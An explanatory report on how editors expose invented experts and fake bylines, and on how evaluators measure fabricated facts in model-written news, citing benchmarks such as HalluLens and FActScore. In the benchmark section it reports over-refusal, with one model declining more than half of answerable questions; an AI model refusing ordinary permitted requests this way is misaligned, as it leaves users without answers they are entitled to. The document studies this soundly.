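A simple web search would not have exposed Dr Eleni Nicolaou, a supposed art therapist from Cyprus. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found more than 30 recent media appearances by her, including comments on crying therapy for Glamour and on wall colours that calm anxious dogs for Vice. She also had Facebook and LinkedIn profiles and a page on Davincified, a site that sells paint-by-numbers kits and called her its expert in residence.

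All of her profiles led back to Davincified, and Waugh found no sign of a practice. Her photograph appeared to be AI-generated. She didn't answer requests to prove her identity, and Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her after finding that her details were false. This doesn't prove that she was invented, but no editor had good grounds for calling her a therapist.

Her press appearances confirm almost nothing unless at least one publication had checked who she was, just as copies of a false quotation do almost nothing to confirm it. Each new article probably made the next editor less suspicious.

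Companies have a commercial reason to invent experts. Google ranks a site higher if it appears to have real expertise and if respected publications link to it. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts with over 1,000 appearances in the British press. More than 20 of them came from three related companies offering advice on subjects such as gardening and interior design. These experts had no social media profiles and, more tellingly, no way for customers to book their services.

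An implausible range of expertise is another warning sign. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) describes Dan Brown of a London cleaning company, who had commented on both human resources and dishwashers and whose LinkedIn profile listed no previous job. But the publishing director Emma-Elizabeth Byrne says in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) that the best fake profiles are almost undetectable.

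To confirm that a person exists, an editor needs a source that the person, or whoever invented them, doesn't control. This rules out personal websites, LinkedIn pages and photographs. A professional register is usually acceptable because someone else decides who goes on it.

An employer's staff page is good evidence about a person only if the employer is established and has nothing to gain from deception. EFF's website is good evidence about EFF's staff because EFF gains nothing from people invented in its name. Davincified benefits whenever a newspaper quotes Nicolaou, so its website is poor evidence about her. When Press Gazette asked the essay-writing company Academized about its expert Rebecca Leigh, the company said that the profile described a real writer but that the name and photograph weren't real. Even if that is true, a reader can't check the credentials of someone whose name is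 false.

Official-looking identifiers need the same care. Academic papers carry a DOI, a permanent code that identifies a document online. Anyone with a free account can obtain one from the repository Zenodo, so a working DOI may show only that somebody uploaded a file. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers there attributed to two nonexistent journals. The uploaders had entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the registration timestamps, which uploaders can't edit, showed that 99% of the DOIs dated from March and April 2026. The journals' websites also displayed journal identification numbers, one of which belonged to a genuine Chinese periodical.

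Contacting the expert helps, but a reply doesn't always confirm who they are. When Press Gazette approached Barbara Santini, a much-quoted psychologist who didn't exist, somebody answered on WhatsApp and threatened legal action. The journalist Rosie Taylor now phones any expert she doesn't already know. A call shows that a person is there, but may not show who it is. In June 2025, The Telegraph withdrew an interview about school fees after finding that the interviewee had deceived its reporter about his identity. It is safest to call an independent organisation's switchboard and ask to be put through to the expert.

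### Comparing names with pictures and captions

Before researchers had language models that could look things up, some tried to detect machine-written news by checking whether the parts of an article agreed. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (Tan, Plummer and Saenko, 2020) describes a program called DIDAN, which relies on the fact that a news caption usually names somebody or something that the article also names. If a model writes the article without seeing the caption, the names may differ. In one of the paper's examples, the language model Grover wrote about Jon Vernick jumping from an ambulance, while the caption under the photograph named Yaugeni Kralkin.

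The researchers collected about 32,000 New York Times articles with their photographs and captions, and had Grover write a replacement for each. They also made versions with machine-written captions, which brought the total to about 128,000 articles. They tested DIDAN only on the original articles and on Grover's articles with the original captions, because the machine-written captions were clumsy and easy to spot.

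DIDAN first lists the names in the article and in each caption, and records whether they have any in common. It also converts the article's text and the objects in the photograph into numbers, giving more weight to objects that match words in the caption. From these it calculates a score for each picture, between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that a person wrote the article. It combines the scores like this:

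p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If an article has two pictures with scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. One well-matched picture is therefore enough for a high score, even if another doesn't fit at all. Three poorly matched pictures scoring 0.3 each give 0.66, so a forger could raise the score by adding pictures.

To train DIDAN, the researchers paired real articles with pictures and captions from other articles, so it learned to recognise mismatches without being trained on any machine-written text. The table shows how often DIDAN correctly distinguished human-written articles from those written by the largest Grover model. Guessing would score about 50%.

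| Training data | Without comparing names | Comparing names |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles, some with mismatched pictures | 54.5% | 64.1% |
| Real articles and Grover's articles | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| Real articles, mismatched pictures and Grover's articles | 70.3% | 85.6% |

Comparing names helped in every case. Captions were far more useful than photographs. The best version still scored 81.9% without the photographs, but only 56.9% without the captions. When the training articles came from a smaller version of Grover, the score dropped from 85.6% to 77.6%.

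People found the task difficult. Untrained readers recognised 43% of Grover's articles as machine-written when the articles had real captions. Tan and colleagues first showed other readers examples of mismatches, and those readers recognised 57%.

DIDAN worked partly because Grover had not seen the captions. A forger can now give a chatbot the caption and ask for an article to match, so the names in the two will agree. A genuine article can also fail the comparison, because newspapers often use a loosely related picture, such as a flag beside a story about a prime minister. The comparison uses nothing outside the article, so it can't show whether any of the people exist.

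Later researchers turned to a more common trick, pairing a real photograph with a caption from a different event. In 2021, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach released *NewsCLIPpings*, a large collection of such pairs in which a program had chosen photographs that seemed to fit the false captions. The following year, Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz built a system that checks a pair much as an editor checks a name, by searching the web for both the photograph and the caption and comparing them with what it finds.

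Tan and colleagues used real photographs because machine-generated images were fairly easy to detect in 2020. Newsrooms can no longer assume this. Tobitt reports that in May 2026 The Telegraph, The Sun and several other newspapers published a picture of Thai police officers who had supposedly caught a drug dealer while undercover in drag. The picture matched the story and came from a real police station's Facebook page, but somebody had used AI to add the costumes.

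## Checking whether the author is real

An editor's other checks often depend on the byline being real. When the people in an article are hard to find, the editor usually asks the reporter for notes and phone numbers. This doesn't help if the reporter doesn't exist or is lying about who they are.

### Three kinds of fake byline

People use "fake byline" for three situations that need different checks: a publisher invents a staff writer, a freelancer deceives an editor about who they are, or a publisher puts a real person's name on an article that the person didn't write.

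| Byline | Who is best placed to check | What usually exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff writer invented by the publisher** | Readers, other reporters, former staff | A claimed employer's denial, or a portrait that comes from elsewhere |
| **Freelancer under a false identity** | The editor who commissions the article | Other editors, a call, requests for notes, payment details |
| **Real person's name on someone else's text** | The person named | Asking that person, or sometimes an impossible number of articles |

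The best-known early case of invented writers occurred at Sports Illustrated. In November 2023, the technology news site Futurism reported that the magazine had published product reviews under false names with AI-generated portraits. One invented author, whose biography said he had spent much of his life outdoors, had a portrait that was for sale on a website that sells such pictures. Tobitt records that the magazine's publisher blamed a supplier, AdVon Commerce. AdVon said people had written the reviews under pen names to protect their privacy, but two sources told Futurism that AI had generated the content.

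Brown Brothers Media did the same on a much larger scale. The company buys struggling news sites and fills them with AI-generated articles. Dupré and Christian (2026) count many thousands of these a month in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. The company has more than 50 author personas, according to GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*. Two of them were credited as authors at Space Daily, a three-decade-old site. Dr Katherine Chen had supposedly spent 15 years designing spacecraft systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Dr James Whitfield was supposedly a medical researcher at the European Space Agency.

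For *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, Tangermann (2026) contacted the claimed employers. The European Space Agency said it had no record of Whitfield ever working there. NASA declined to comment, so the evidence on Chen was weaker. NASA's website never mentions her, but it wouldn't necessarily mention every former engineer. The company then admitted that before May 2026 its bylines "did not identify real people" and that some of the credentials were false. A vaguer biography, with no employer to contact, would have been harder to disprove.

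After May, the company's sites switched to bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team", which Tobitt notes they used even on personal essays. Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing by September 30, at least temporarily.

None of these searches helps when the name belongs to a real journalist. In September 2026, Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter for The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, found that the newspaper's website, Cleveland.com, had published a story under her byline while she was on her honeymoon. She wrote on X that she hadn't written or reviewed a word of it. The site removed her name, said the byline was an error, and credited the story to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools. A reader who looked Durbin up would have found a real reporter with a long record at the paper, and could have learned only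 from her that the story wasn't hers.

### Earlier work, links and portraits

An editor can start checking an unknown freelancer by searching for their earlier articles, which takes a few minutes. In September 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, asked freelancers for stories about private health care. Victoria Goldiee offered one about "membership medicine" and said she had written for three Canadian publications, The Globe and Mail, The Walrus and Maisonneuve. He searched for her name with each title and found nothing. When he asked for examples, she sent a link to a newsletter from The Walrus that didn't carry her byline, and The Walrus confirmed that she hadn't written it.

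Writing to a writer's earlier editors can help, as well as reading the articles. Two pieces by Goldiee had disappeared from the site PS, and a former editor there told Hune-Brown that the pieces had borrowed far too heavily from other publications. Hune-Brown was the third editor in a couple of months to ask her about Goldiee. After Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press published a suspect column in April 2026, he searched for the writer's name together with a company on their résumé and found an editor who had already caught the same person.

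Published articles, like an expert's press appearances, are poor proof of identity if no outlet checked who the writer was. Tobitt (2025) found in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* that Margaux Blanchard sold work to at least six publications and used links to it to win more commissions. One editor had turned her down after she sent him two academic papers as her own. She had pasted her name over the real authors' names on the first page but missed the original surname at the top of the later pages. He admitted that he might have believed her if he had seen her later bylines. Dupré (2026) reports in *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets* that four financial writers with articles in Forbes, HuffPost and other outlets now face similar doubts.

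Nor does one genuine article vouch for the rest. Goldiee really had interviewed the actor Nico Santos for Vogue Philippines, his publicist said.

Comparing several articles by the same writer can reveal contradictions that an editor handling one at a time could easily miss. After the reports about Blanchard, who had written two first-person essays for Business Insider, the site investigated and removed 38 essays in all. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* describes several such contradictions. "Tim Stevensen" had two daughters and a son in one essay and only "sons" four months later. "Nate Giovanni" had a wife at home with a newborn in March, but in May the couple had spent two years travelling the world as house sitters, and London was listed as one of the countries they visited. This check only works when an author has published several personal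 pieces. Honest essayists also change details to protect their children, so the editor should ask about a contradiction before drawing a conclusion.

Checking links and social accounts is even quicker. The Mississippi columnist's email signature listed several social media accounts, and every link was dead or led to an account that didn't exist. Edwards clicked on them only after publication. Working links are much weaker evidence, and some honest writers avoid social media. An editor who doubts a writer should save copies of the writer's online pages before raising those doubts. After Hune-Brown confronted Goldiee, her online portfolio vanished, an X account with her handle disappeared, and her page on Muck Rack, a site that lists journalists' work, became private.

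The next step is to run the author's portrait through a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of the picture on the web. Stevensen's photograph of himself and his daughters turned out to show a man who had written about his step-daughters for a London newspaper months earlier. Another Business Insider essayist, "Amarilis J. Yera", said she had bought a house an hour outside Houston in 2019 for $245,000. Her photograph of it showed a new house in Dallas, on sale in 2025 for $379,000.

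A newly generated portrait has no other copies online, so an image search that finds no matches doesn't show that the portrait is real. Edwards noticed that the Mississippi columnist's headshot was AI-generated only when he looked at it more closely. A match can mislead too. One of the removed Business Insider bylines, Onyeka Nwelue, is also the name of a Nigerian-born author who has said that scammers use his identity and photographs. Searching for a photograph stolen in this way would lead to a real writer with the right name. The editor should then contact that writer through an address found independently, such as a publisher's, and ask whether they sent the pitch.

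### Talking to the writer and asking for notes

Before Hune-Brown arranged to speak to Goldiee, a doctor told him that she had never heard of Goldiee, who claimed to have interviewed her. Ten minutes before their video call, Goldiee changed it to a voice call. When he asked where in Toronto she lived, she said "Bloor", which is one of the city's busiest streets. She said that her personal assistant had talked to the doctor, and that most of her Canadian articles were in print. Then Hune-Brown mentioned a professor quoted in another of her articles, who had told him that they never spoke. Goldiee hung up and hasn't answered his emails since. The Guardian, Dwell, Outrider and the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed articles by her after he contacted them.

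Goldiee answered quickly and cheerfully for most of the call, and an editor who hadn't prepared might have hired her. Hune-Brown could test her answers because he already knew some of them.

A call to an author, like a call to an unfamiliar expert, may show only that somebody is there, and a person who invents interviews can still talk pleasantly about them. An editor at The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, was all but certain that a man sending a flurry of pitches had no interest in serious journalism, yet the man readily agreed to a video call. A social scientist told Hune-Brown about research participants who switched off their cameras and paused for a long time before each answer, presumably to consult ChatGPT. Software can also change a face or a voice during a live call. And a shy person on a bad line can sound evasive while telling the truth.

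Asking for notes and contacts takes longer, but it tests the reporting itself. In August 2025, Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, a feature on Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where scientists supposedly trained death investigators on human remains. Furedi couldn't find the town, which doesn't exist. Blanchard replied that "Gravemont doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. When he asked to see the requests, which an honest reporter could have sent the same day, she ignored the question.

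Another editor exposed Blanchard by accident, after rejecting her pitch as too general and making up an example to show what the magazine wanted. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that Blanchard replied with a reporting plan that included interviewing the made-up example. Setting such a trap on purpose would be a bad idea, because a nervous beginner might also promise to look for a person the editor had suggested.

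Some reporters have good reasons to withhold a contact, for instance if a source could lose a job. An editor can offer to keep the name confidential, or can accept other evidence such as messages or photographs. First-person essays are harder to check because they may have no interviewees, and the writer's notes would only be more of the writer's own words. Goldiee's essay for The Guardian vividly described discovering underground music in England but had no quotations. Hune-Brown doubts that she ever lived there, but her contradictory accounts of where she lived were almost the only thing he could check.

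### Payment details

In May 2025, Wired published Blanchard's article about couples who marry inside games such as Minecraft. The magazine's managers later wrote that nothing had alarmed them during editing and that she had answered their notes "promptly and amicably". But in the days after publication, she couldn't supply enough information for Wired's payment system and insisted on being paid by PayPal or cheque. An editor then ran the article through two detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. Wired withdrew it only after looking more closely at the details and writing to her again.

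The Mississippi Free Press column about the gig economy had also seemed normal to its editor. He became suspicious when the writer sent an invoice under a different name.

In both cases, the prose got through editing and a request for money exposed the author. Goldiee's writing also impressed an experienced editor, but a web search and the doctor's denial then raised suspicions, and the phone call nearly settled the matter. The Daily Beast also ran the deleted Business Insider essays through detection software, which didn't class them as written word for word by AI. People may have written some of them, or the software may have missed the machine writing.

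Payment is a useful check because a bank or tax office has usually confirmed a person's legal name before an outlet can pay them. The main weakness in these cases was that Wired and the Mississippi Free Press learned of the problem after publication. An outlet can ask for the same details when it commissions an article.

The name on an invoice may differ from the byline because the writer changed their name after marrying, works through a company or uses a pen name. A matching name doesn't show that the article is true, since a dishonest writer can invent everything in it and still bill under their own name.

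### Too many articles

Outsiders without access to an outlet's invoices can still count its articles. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) found at least 52 articles under the name Cris Tolomia on the business site Quartz on October 8, 2026. They covered subjects including dog breeds, cybersecurity and drug research, and Waugh estimated the total at around 20,000 words a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is one article about every nine minutes. In *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*, the founder of the Manchester newsletter The Mill recalls local reporters whose employer wanted 14 stories a day, or one every 34 minutes. They met the target by rewriting press releases, which left no time for reporting.

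Quartz gives no photograph, biography or email address for Tolomia, but Tolomia appears to be a real digital marketing expert. A high number of articles is therefore evidence of heavy AI use and little reporting, but it is almost no help in determining whether the author exists. It is more useful for spotting articles falsely credited to a real person. Columbia Journalism Review describes a site called Sriwijaya News that credited the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour with dozens of articles a day, on subjects ranging from football to Bitcoin prices.

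A large number of articles under one byline can also have an innocent explanation, such as an editor who posts news agency copy under their own name. Nor does a low count show that the author is real, because a publisher can spread its output over 50 invented people, and a freelancer who sells one false article a month won't stand out by volume. The Cleveland.com byline, for example, appeared on a single story.

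### Honest writers who look suspicious

Nearly every warning sign here also appears among honest writers, so these checks have the same base-rate problem as detectors. Suppose that 10 of 200 new writers use false identities. Eight of those 10 want payment by PayPal, as do 19 of the 190 honest writers, perhaps because they live abroad and bank transfers are expensive. An editor who turned away all 27 would stop most of the impostors, but 19 of the people rejected would be honest.

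Writers abroad are especially likely to be wrongly suspected. Edwards noticed that the other fake columns in his inbox all appeared to come from outside the United States, and Hune-Brown believes that Goldiee is from Nigeria or lives there. Location alone is a bad reason to reject anyone, but it mattered to The Grind, the Toronto magazine that challenged its freelancers in 2025. A writer who had described the interiors of two local restaurants turned out to be outside Canada, and then admitted that the characters and places were "fictional composites". The writer's location would not have been suspicious if the essay had been about their own city.

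New writers lose out even when nobody accuses them of anything. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes a desk head at a British tabloid who receives "a blizzard" of AI pitches. After weeks on the Goldiee case, Hune-Brown went back to the other pitches in his inbox. He thought some were probably from promising young writers, but he couldn't bear to look for them. He likes to give about two stories in seven to new and emerging writers. In a conversation republished by The Local, he said he didn't know how such writers would now win an editor's trust, but he wouldn't give up and work only with people he knew.

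The other speaker, Carmine Starnino, who edits The Walrus, said that his magazine was moving towards seasoned writers with a recognisable voice. Hune-Brown no longer thinks that an editor can reliably tell from the prose whether a person wrote it, and puts more weight on whether the writer attended the event and phoned people. Hune-Brown's approach is fairer to beginners, who can produce interview notes well before they have a reputation. It also suits the cases of Goldiee and Blanchard better, since their prose had already won over several editors.

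Some writers need a pseudonym, for example to describe an abusive partner or criticise an employer. AdVon used privacy to defend the Sports Illustrated bylines, which shows how easily this argument can be misused. A pseudonym needn't deceive readers if the outlet tells them that it has changed the name. Chen's byline at Space Daily came with a claim of 15 years of experience that nobody had, which gave readers a false reason to trust the article. An outlet can print a pseudonym safely if an editor knows who the writer is, has checked any credentials in the biography and can reach the writer when a reader complains. Payment details help with this, as long as the outlet keeps them confidential.

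In response, the Mississippi Free Press now recruits more through local networks and favours Mississippi subjects, which suits unknown local writers but not those abroad. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor, began asking writers for their interviewees' identification. This takes effort to fake, but it is a lot to ask of a private person who has agreed to a short conversation. In a memo reproduced in *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025), Business Insider's editor-in-chief told staff that the site had "bolstered" its verification, but gave no details.

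Wired said that first-time contributors should generally get a proper fact-check and a second edit from a senior editor. This costs more than most of the other measures, and small outlets may not be able to afford it for everyone. But every newcomer goes through the same process, whether or not an editor suspects them. Outlets with less money could at least ask every new writer for a call, payment details and a contact for one interviewee when they commission an article. They could list these requirements in the call for pitches so that nobody takes them as an accusation.

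## Measuring how often a model invents facts when it writes news

To measure how often a model invents facts, an evaluator has it write many articles under controlled conditions, checks each one, and counts the errors. A single article with an invented expert can't show whether the model invents experts in every second article or once in a thousand. The measured rate depends at least as much on how the evaluator sets up the test as on the model.

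### What the model works from

A closed-book test measures what the model makes up when given only a headline or a request. In a source-grounded test, the model also receives documents, and the evaluator checks whether it sticks to them. If the model can search the web, the test also covers the search tool, and the same request may produce a different article next week, so the evaluator has to save the pages the model retrieved.

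This choice can change the result greatly. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o questions that needed long answers from memory, and Wikipedia supported 71% of the claims in its answers. They also cite a public leaderboard on which, in December 2024, the same model had a hallucination rate of only 1.5% when summarising documents from CNN and the Daily Mail. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of claims and the second a share of summaries. But a low rate for summaries clearly doesn't show how a model behaves when a reporter gives it only a headline. A newsroom should test a model in the setting its reporters use.

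An evaluator should also report results separately for events before and after a model's training cut-off, and give each model's cut-off date, because a newer model has an unfair advantage on events that an older one never encountered. With old events, the model may also recite the original articles from its training text. Using last week's news avoids this problem until models are trained on it.

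Some tests use events that never happened, such as a solvent spill in the nonexistent town of Eddermouth. The model should decline to write the article or ask for a source. The request has to make clear that the user wants a news report, because a model should invent details for someone writing a novel.

It is better to test the model at the temperature reporters use, and have it write several articles about each event. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. Lowering it makes the model write nearly the same article every time, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test.

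### Continuing real news articles

*UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested closed-book writing with Chinese news from January 2015 to January 2017, old enough that the models had probably encountered the events in training. The researchers cut each article after its opening and had five Chinese models continue it without any instructions. They used the rest of the original article as the reference.

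For each article, the researchers then used a program to rank the five continuations for fluency and picked the one from the top three whose keywords matched the original article least. GPT-4 compared that continuation's keywords with the original and explained any that looked wrong, and people checked GPT-4's verdicts. The researchers kept 5,141 of the 17,714 candidates, all with confirmed hallucinations. Between 25% and 31% of the keywords in these were hallucinated, with the highest share in sport, business and market news, which is full of numbers.

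The researchers chose the continuations most likely to contain errors and discarded the ones without any, so these percentages show only how inaccurate the flawed continuations were, not how often the models hallucinate.

Liang and colleagues used the collection to test 11 models. When asked whether a particular keyword was hallucinated, two versions of GPT-4 were right about 70% of the time and the other nine models between 50% and 54%, which is close to guessing. The models also wrote continuations of their own, which the researchers scored by keyword precision:

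keyword precision = keywords that also appear in the original article / all keywords in the continuation

The scores ranged from 25% to 34%. A keyword counts only if the original article contains exactly the same words, so a true detail that the reporter left out counts against the model, as does a correct name in a different form. The scores therefore don't mean that most of the keywords were false. Aquila-34B scored highest, but its continuations were 14% shorter than the runner-up's, and the researchers suspect that this helped it.

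The models are long out of date, but the method is still an easy way to test closed-book writing. To get a realistic rate, an evaluator only needs to keep every continuation, including the accurate ones.

### Asking about things that do not exist

Bang and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer questions about things that don't exist. They made up thousands of names for species and medicines by mixing parts of real ones, and checked that no database listed them. They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and searched the web to confirm that none existed. Evaluators can generate new names for every test, so a model can't pass by memorising the old ones.

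The researchers then asked 13 models about these things. They calculated a false acceptance rate, the share of answers that treated the thing as real. In a separate test, they asked short questions that can be answered from Wikipedia and recorded how often each model declined to answer. The table shows four of the models, all from 2024.

| Model | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined answerable questions |
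|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| **Claude 3 Sonnet** | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| **GPT-4o** | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

Businesses and events are closer to news, and all 13 models did better on them than on species and medicines. Llama 3.1 405B accepted by far the fewest inventions, but it also declined more than half of the questions it should have been able to answer. GPT-4o accepted more inventions but answered 53% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with Llama's 32%. A program that declined every question would have a perfect false acceptance rate but would be useless. Anyone who tests a model with invented events should therefore include real ones too and report how often the model declines each kind.

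Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly than most people do, applying it only to answers that conflict with the model's training text or with the documents it was given. If a model trained up to 2023 names the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is outdated but not hallucinated. A newspaper would have to correct the sentence whether the answer is outdated or hallucinated, so a news test should count it as an error and record the cause separately.

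### Counting errors in the articles

To score a set of generated articles, the evaluator looks up the names and compares the quotations with their sources, as an editor would for a single suspect article. Four rates summarise the results:

invented-entity rate = named entities without support / all named entities

verbatim-quotation rate = quotations that match the source word for word / all quotations

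fabricated-quotation rate = quotations with no original / all quotations

serious-error rate = articles with at least one serious error / all articles

Altered quotations, which have an original but don't match it, make up the remainder. The invented-entity rate is an upper estimate, because some of the people checkers can't trace will be real. The evaluator should also decide what counts as a serious error before reading any articles. One reasonable test is whether a newspaper would have to print a correction.

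An article can also contain errors that involve no name or quotation, such as a statement that a fire started in the kitchen when it started in the garage. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by splitting a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Take the invented sentence *Mayor Ilse Corrant, a former bus driver, will close the Quarrel Street library on 3 March*. It contains four claims: Corrant is the mayor, she used to drive a bus, she will close the library, and the date is 3 March. If the council's documents support all of them except the bus driving, the score is 75%:

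FActScore of a text = claims that the source supports / all claims in the text

A model's score is the average score of the texts it writes, excluding requests it declines. Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because a sentence often contains both supported and unsupported claims, as 40% did in biographies by the original ChatGPT.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, then paid people to check every claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42% of InstructGPT's claims, 58% of ChatGPT's and 71% of those by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages are out of date.

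Some of the patterns have probably lasted longer. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, which fits the theory that models invent most about subjects that appear rarely in their training text. All three systems also made more errors later in the text, so checking only the opening paragraphs will overstate their accuracy. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since they accompanied 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported ones.

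The score relies on assumptions that suit biographies better than news. It assumes that people can agree on whether the source supports a claim and that the source doesn't contradict itself, but early reports of a disaster often give conflicting death tolls. It also gives every claim the same weight, so naming the wrong man as a murder suspect lowers the score no more than getting the weekday wrong. The serious-error rate partly compensates for these problems.

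Later methods such as SAFE and VeriScore still split texts into claims but check them against web search results. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that it works for a wider range of topics. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticizes all these methods because a flat list of claims loses their order and grouping. For example, they could miss that an article about a court case wrongly put the confession before the arrest if it described each event correctly.

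### Short and vague articles

A model can do well on all of these measures by writing very little, because a sentence like "Police arrested a man on Tuesday" contains few facts to get wrong. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same share of supported claims, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. They recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of requests the model declined alongside the score.

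Other researchers combine accuracy and coverage in one number. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the usual formulas, for a text with S supported and N unsupported claims:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall@K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K combines these two as the ordinary F1 score does. K is the number of supported claims that a complete text should contain. If the model writes from a document, K can be the number of claims in that document. Bang and colleagues set K at 32 for answers from memory.

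Suppose K is 20. A short article with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 33%. A longer article with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89%. The second article is more informative, but it contains five unsupported claims, and most editors would rather print the first. So F1 is useful for comparing models but shouldn't replace the error rates.

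Measuring coverage as well as precision can change which model scores higher. In the HalluLens test of long answers, Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama 3.1 405B (65% compared with 57%). But Llama had higher recall (74% compared with 59%) and a slightly higher F1 score, which combines the two measures.

A model could still raise its recall@K by padding an article with true but trivial claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids this by listing the facts a good answer should contain and counting how many appear. For a news test, the evaluator can make such a list from the source documents before the model writes anything. The list might include how many people were hurt and who is investigating.

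Asking a model to be complete may not help. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested models on motor races, where complete data made it possible to check every claim. When the researchers told five models to include every fact the data supported, average recall fell from 60% to 47%, and only two of the five improved.

Length also affects the serious-error rate, because longer articles, like Grover's longer answers, contain more claims that could be wrong. Evaluators should therefore ask every model for articles of about the same length.

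### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim that the source doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen each contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven seemed wrong because the relevant pages didn't mention them, such as a claim about a film missing from the actor's page. Five were matters of opinion, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and in the last case Wikipedia itself was wrong.

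The opposite also happens. If a police statement gives the wrong street, an article that repeats the mistake will score perfectly against that statement.

Evaluators can keep these cases apart by labelling each claim as supported, contradicted or not found, and then searching more widely for the ones not found. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) labelled answers to a set of Arabic questions, with a separate label for those that got the main question right but added fabricated facts. That label would suit news, where a model often gets the event right but adds invented details. A published "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it includes unsupported claims that may be true.

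### A test of 50 articles

Suppose a model writes 50 articles from source documents, and each article contains 12 named entities and three quotations. Checkers find no support for 48 of the 600 entities. Of the 150 quotations, 30 aren't verbatim. Twelve of these have no original, and the other 18, or 12% of all quotations, are altered. Twenty articles, or 40%, contain at least one serious error.

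Another 50 articles would probably give a slightly different percentage, so the evaluator should also report a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For a share p of n articles, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 20 of 50 test articles contain serious errors, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the model's rate of such articles runs from 27.6% to 53.8%. A test of this size therefore can't show whether the model makes serious errors in under a third of its articles or in more than half.

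The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails when errors are rare. If none of the 50 articles had a serious error, it would run from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never make one, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 7.1%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that even with 100 questions, the textbook interval captured the true value 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

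The other rates need more care because both formulas assume that items are independent, and names in the same article are not. If a model misinterprets a document or never receives it, every name in that article may be wrong. To show how much this could matter, the third column of the table treats every error as independent, while the last column assumes that errors fill whole articles, so that all 48 unsupported entities, for example, come from four articles.

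| Score | Result | Interval if errors are independent | Interval if errors fill whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented-entity rate** | 48 of 600 (8%) | 6.1% to 10.4% | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| **Verbatim-quotation rate** | 120 of 150 (80%) | 72.9% to 85.6% | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| **Fabricated-quotation rate** | 12 of 150 (8%) | 4.6% to 13.5% | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| **Serious-error rate** | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27.6% to 53.8% | 27.6% to 53.8% |

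If errors fill whole articles, checking 12 names in an article gives no more information than checking one, and the test has 50 independent observations instead of 600. Real tests usually fall between the two columns. Miller gives a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a rate, that covers the whole range:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

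Here s is 1 for an unsupported entity and 0 for a supported one, s̄ is the average of s, and n is the total number of entities. The sum runs over every pair of different entities in the same article, counting each pair in both orders. If errors tend to occur together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage.

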